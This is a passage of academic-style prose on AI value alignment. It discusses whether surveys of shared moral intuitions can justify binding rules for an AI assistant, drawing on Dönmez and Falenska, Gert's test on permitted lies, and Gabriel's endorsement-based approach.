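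Dönmez and Falenska draw a related distinction between universality, the assumption that people broadly share certain moral intuitions, and normativity, which concerns how those intuitions become binding. A survey can test whether people share an intuition, but to claim that it is binding, a developer also has to argue for a further premise, such as that people ought to follow rules which everyone affected could accept.

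Opinion can still be relevant to the argument. Gert's test depends on what would happen if everyone knew that a certain kind of lie was allowed, and surveys or experiments could show whether colleagues would keep trusting each other's reassurances. If people with very different outlooks reject a proposed rule after hearing the reasons for it, its supporters should check whether they have overlooked a harm or assumed something that only their own culture takes for granted. A consultation can also show whether people understand the rule and would tolerate an assistant that follows it.

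Actual agreement matters more in Gabriel's approach, because evidence that people with different outlooks endorse a rule supports the claim that they could endorse it. But someone still has to explain why their endorsement should bind a group that rejects the rule, and the group's size doesn't explain that.
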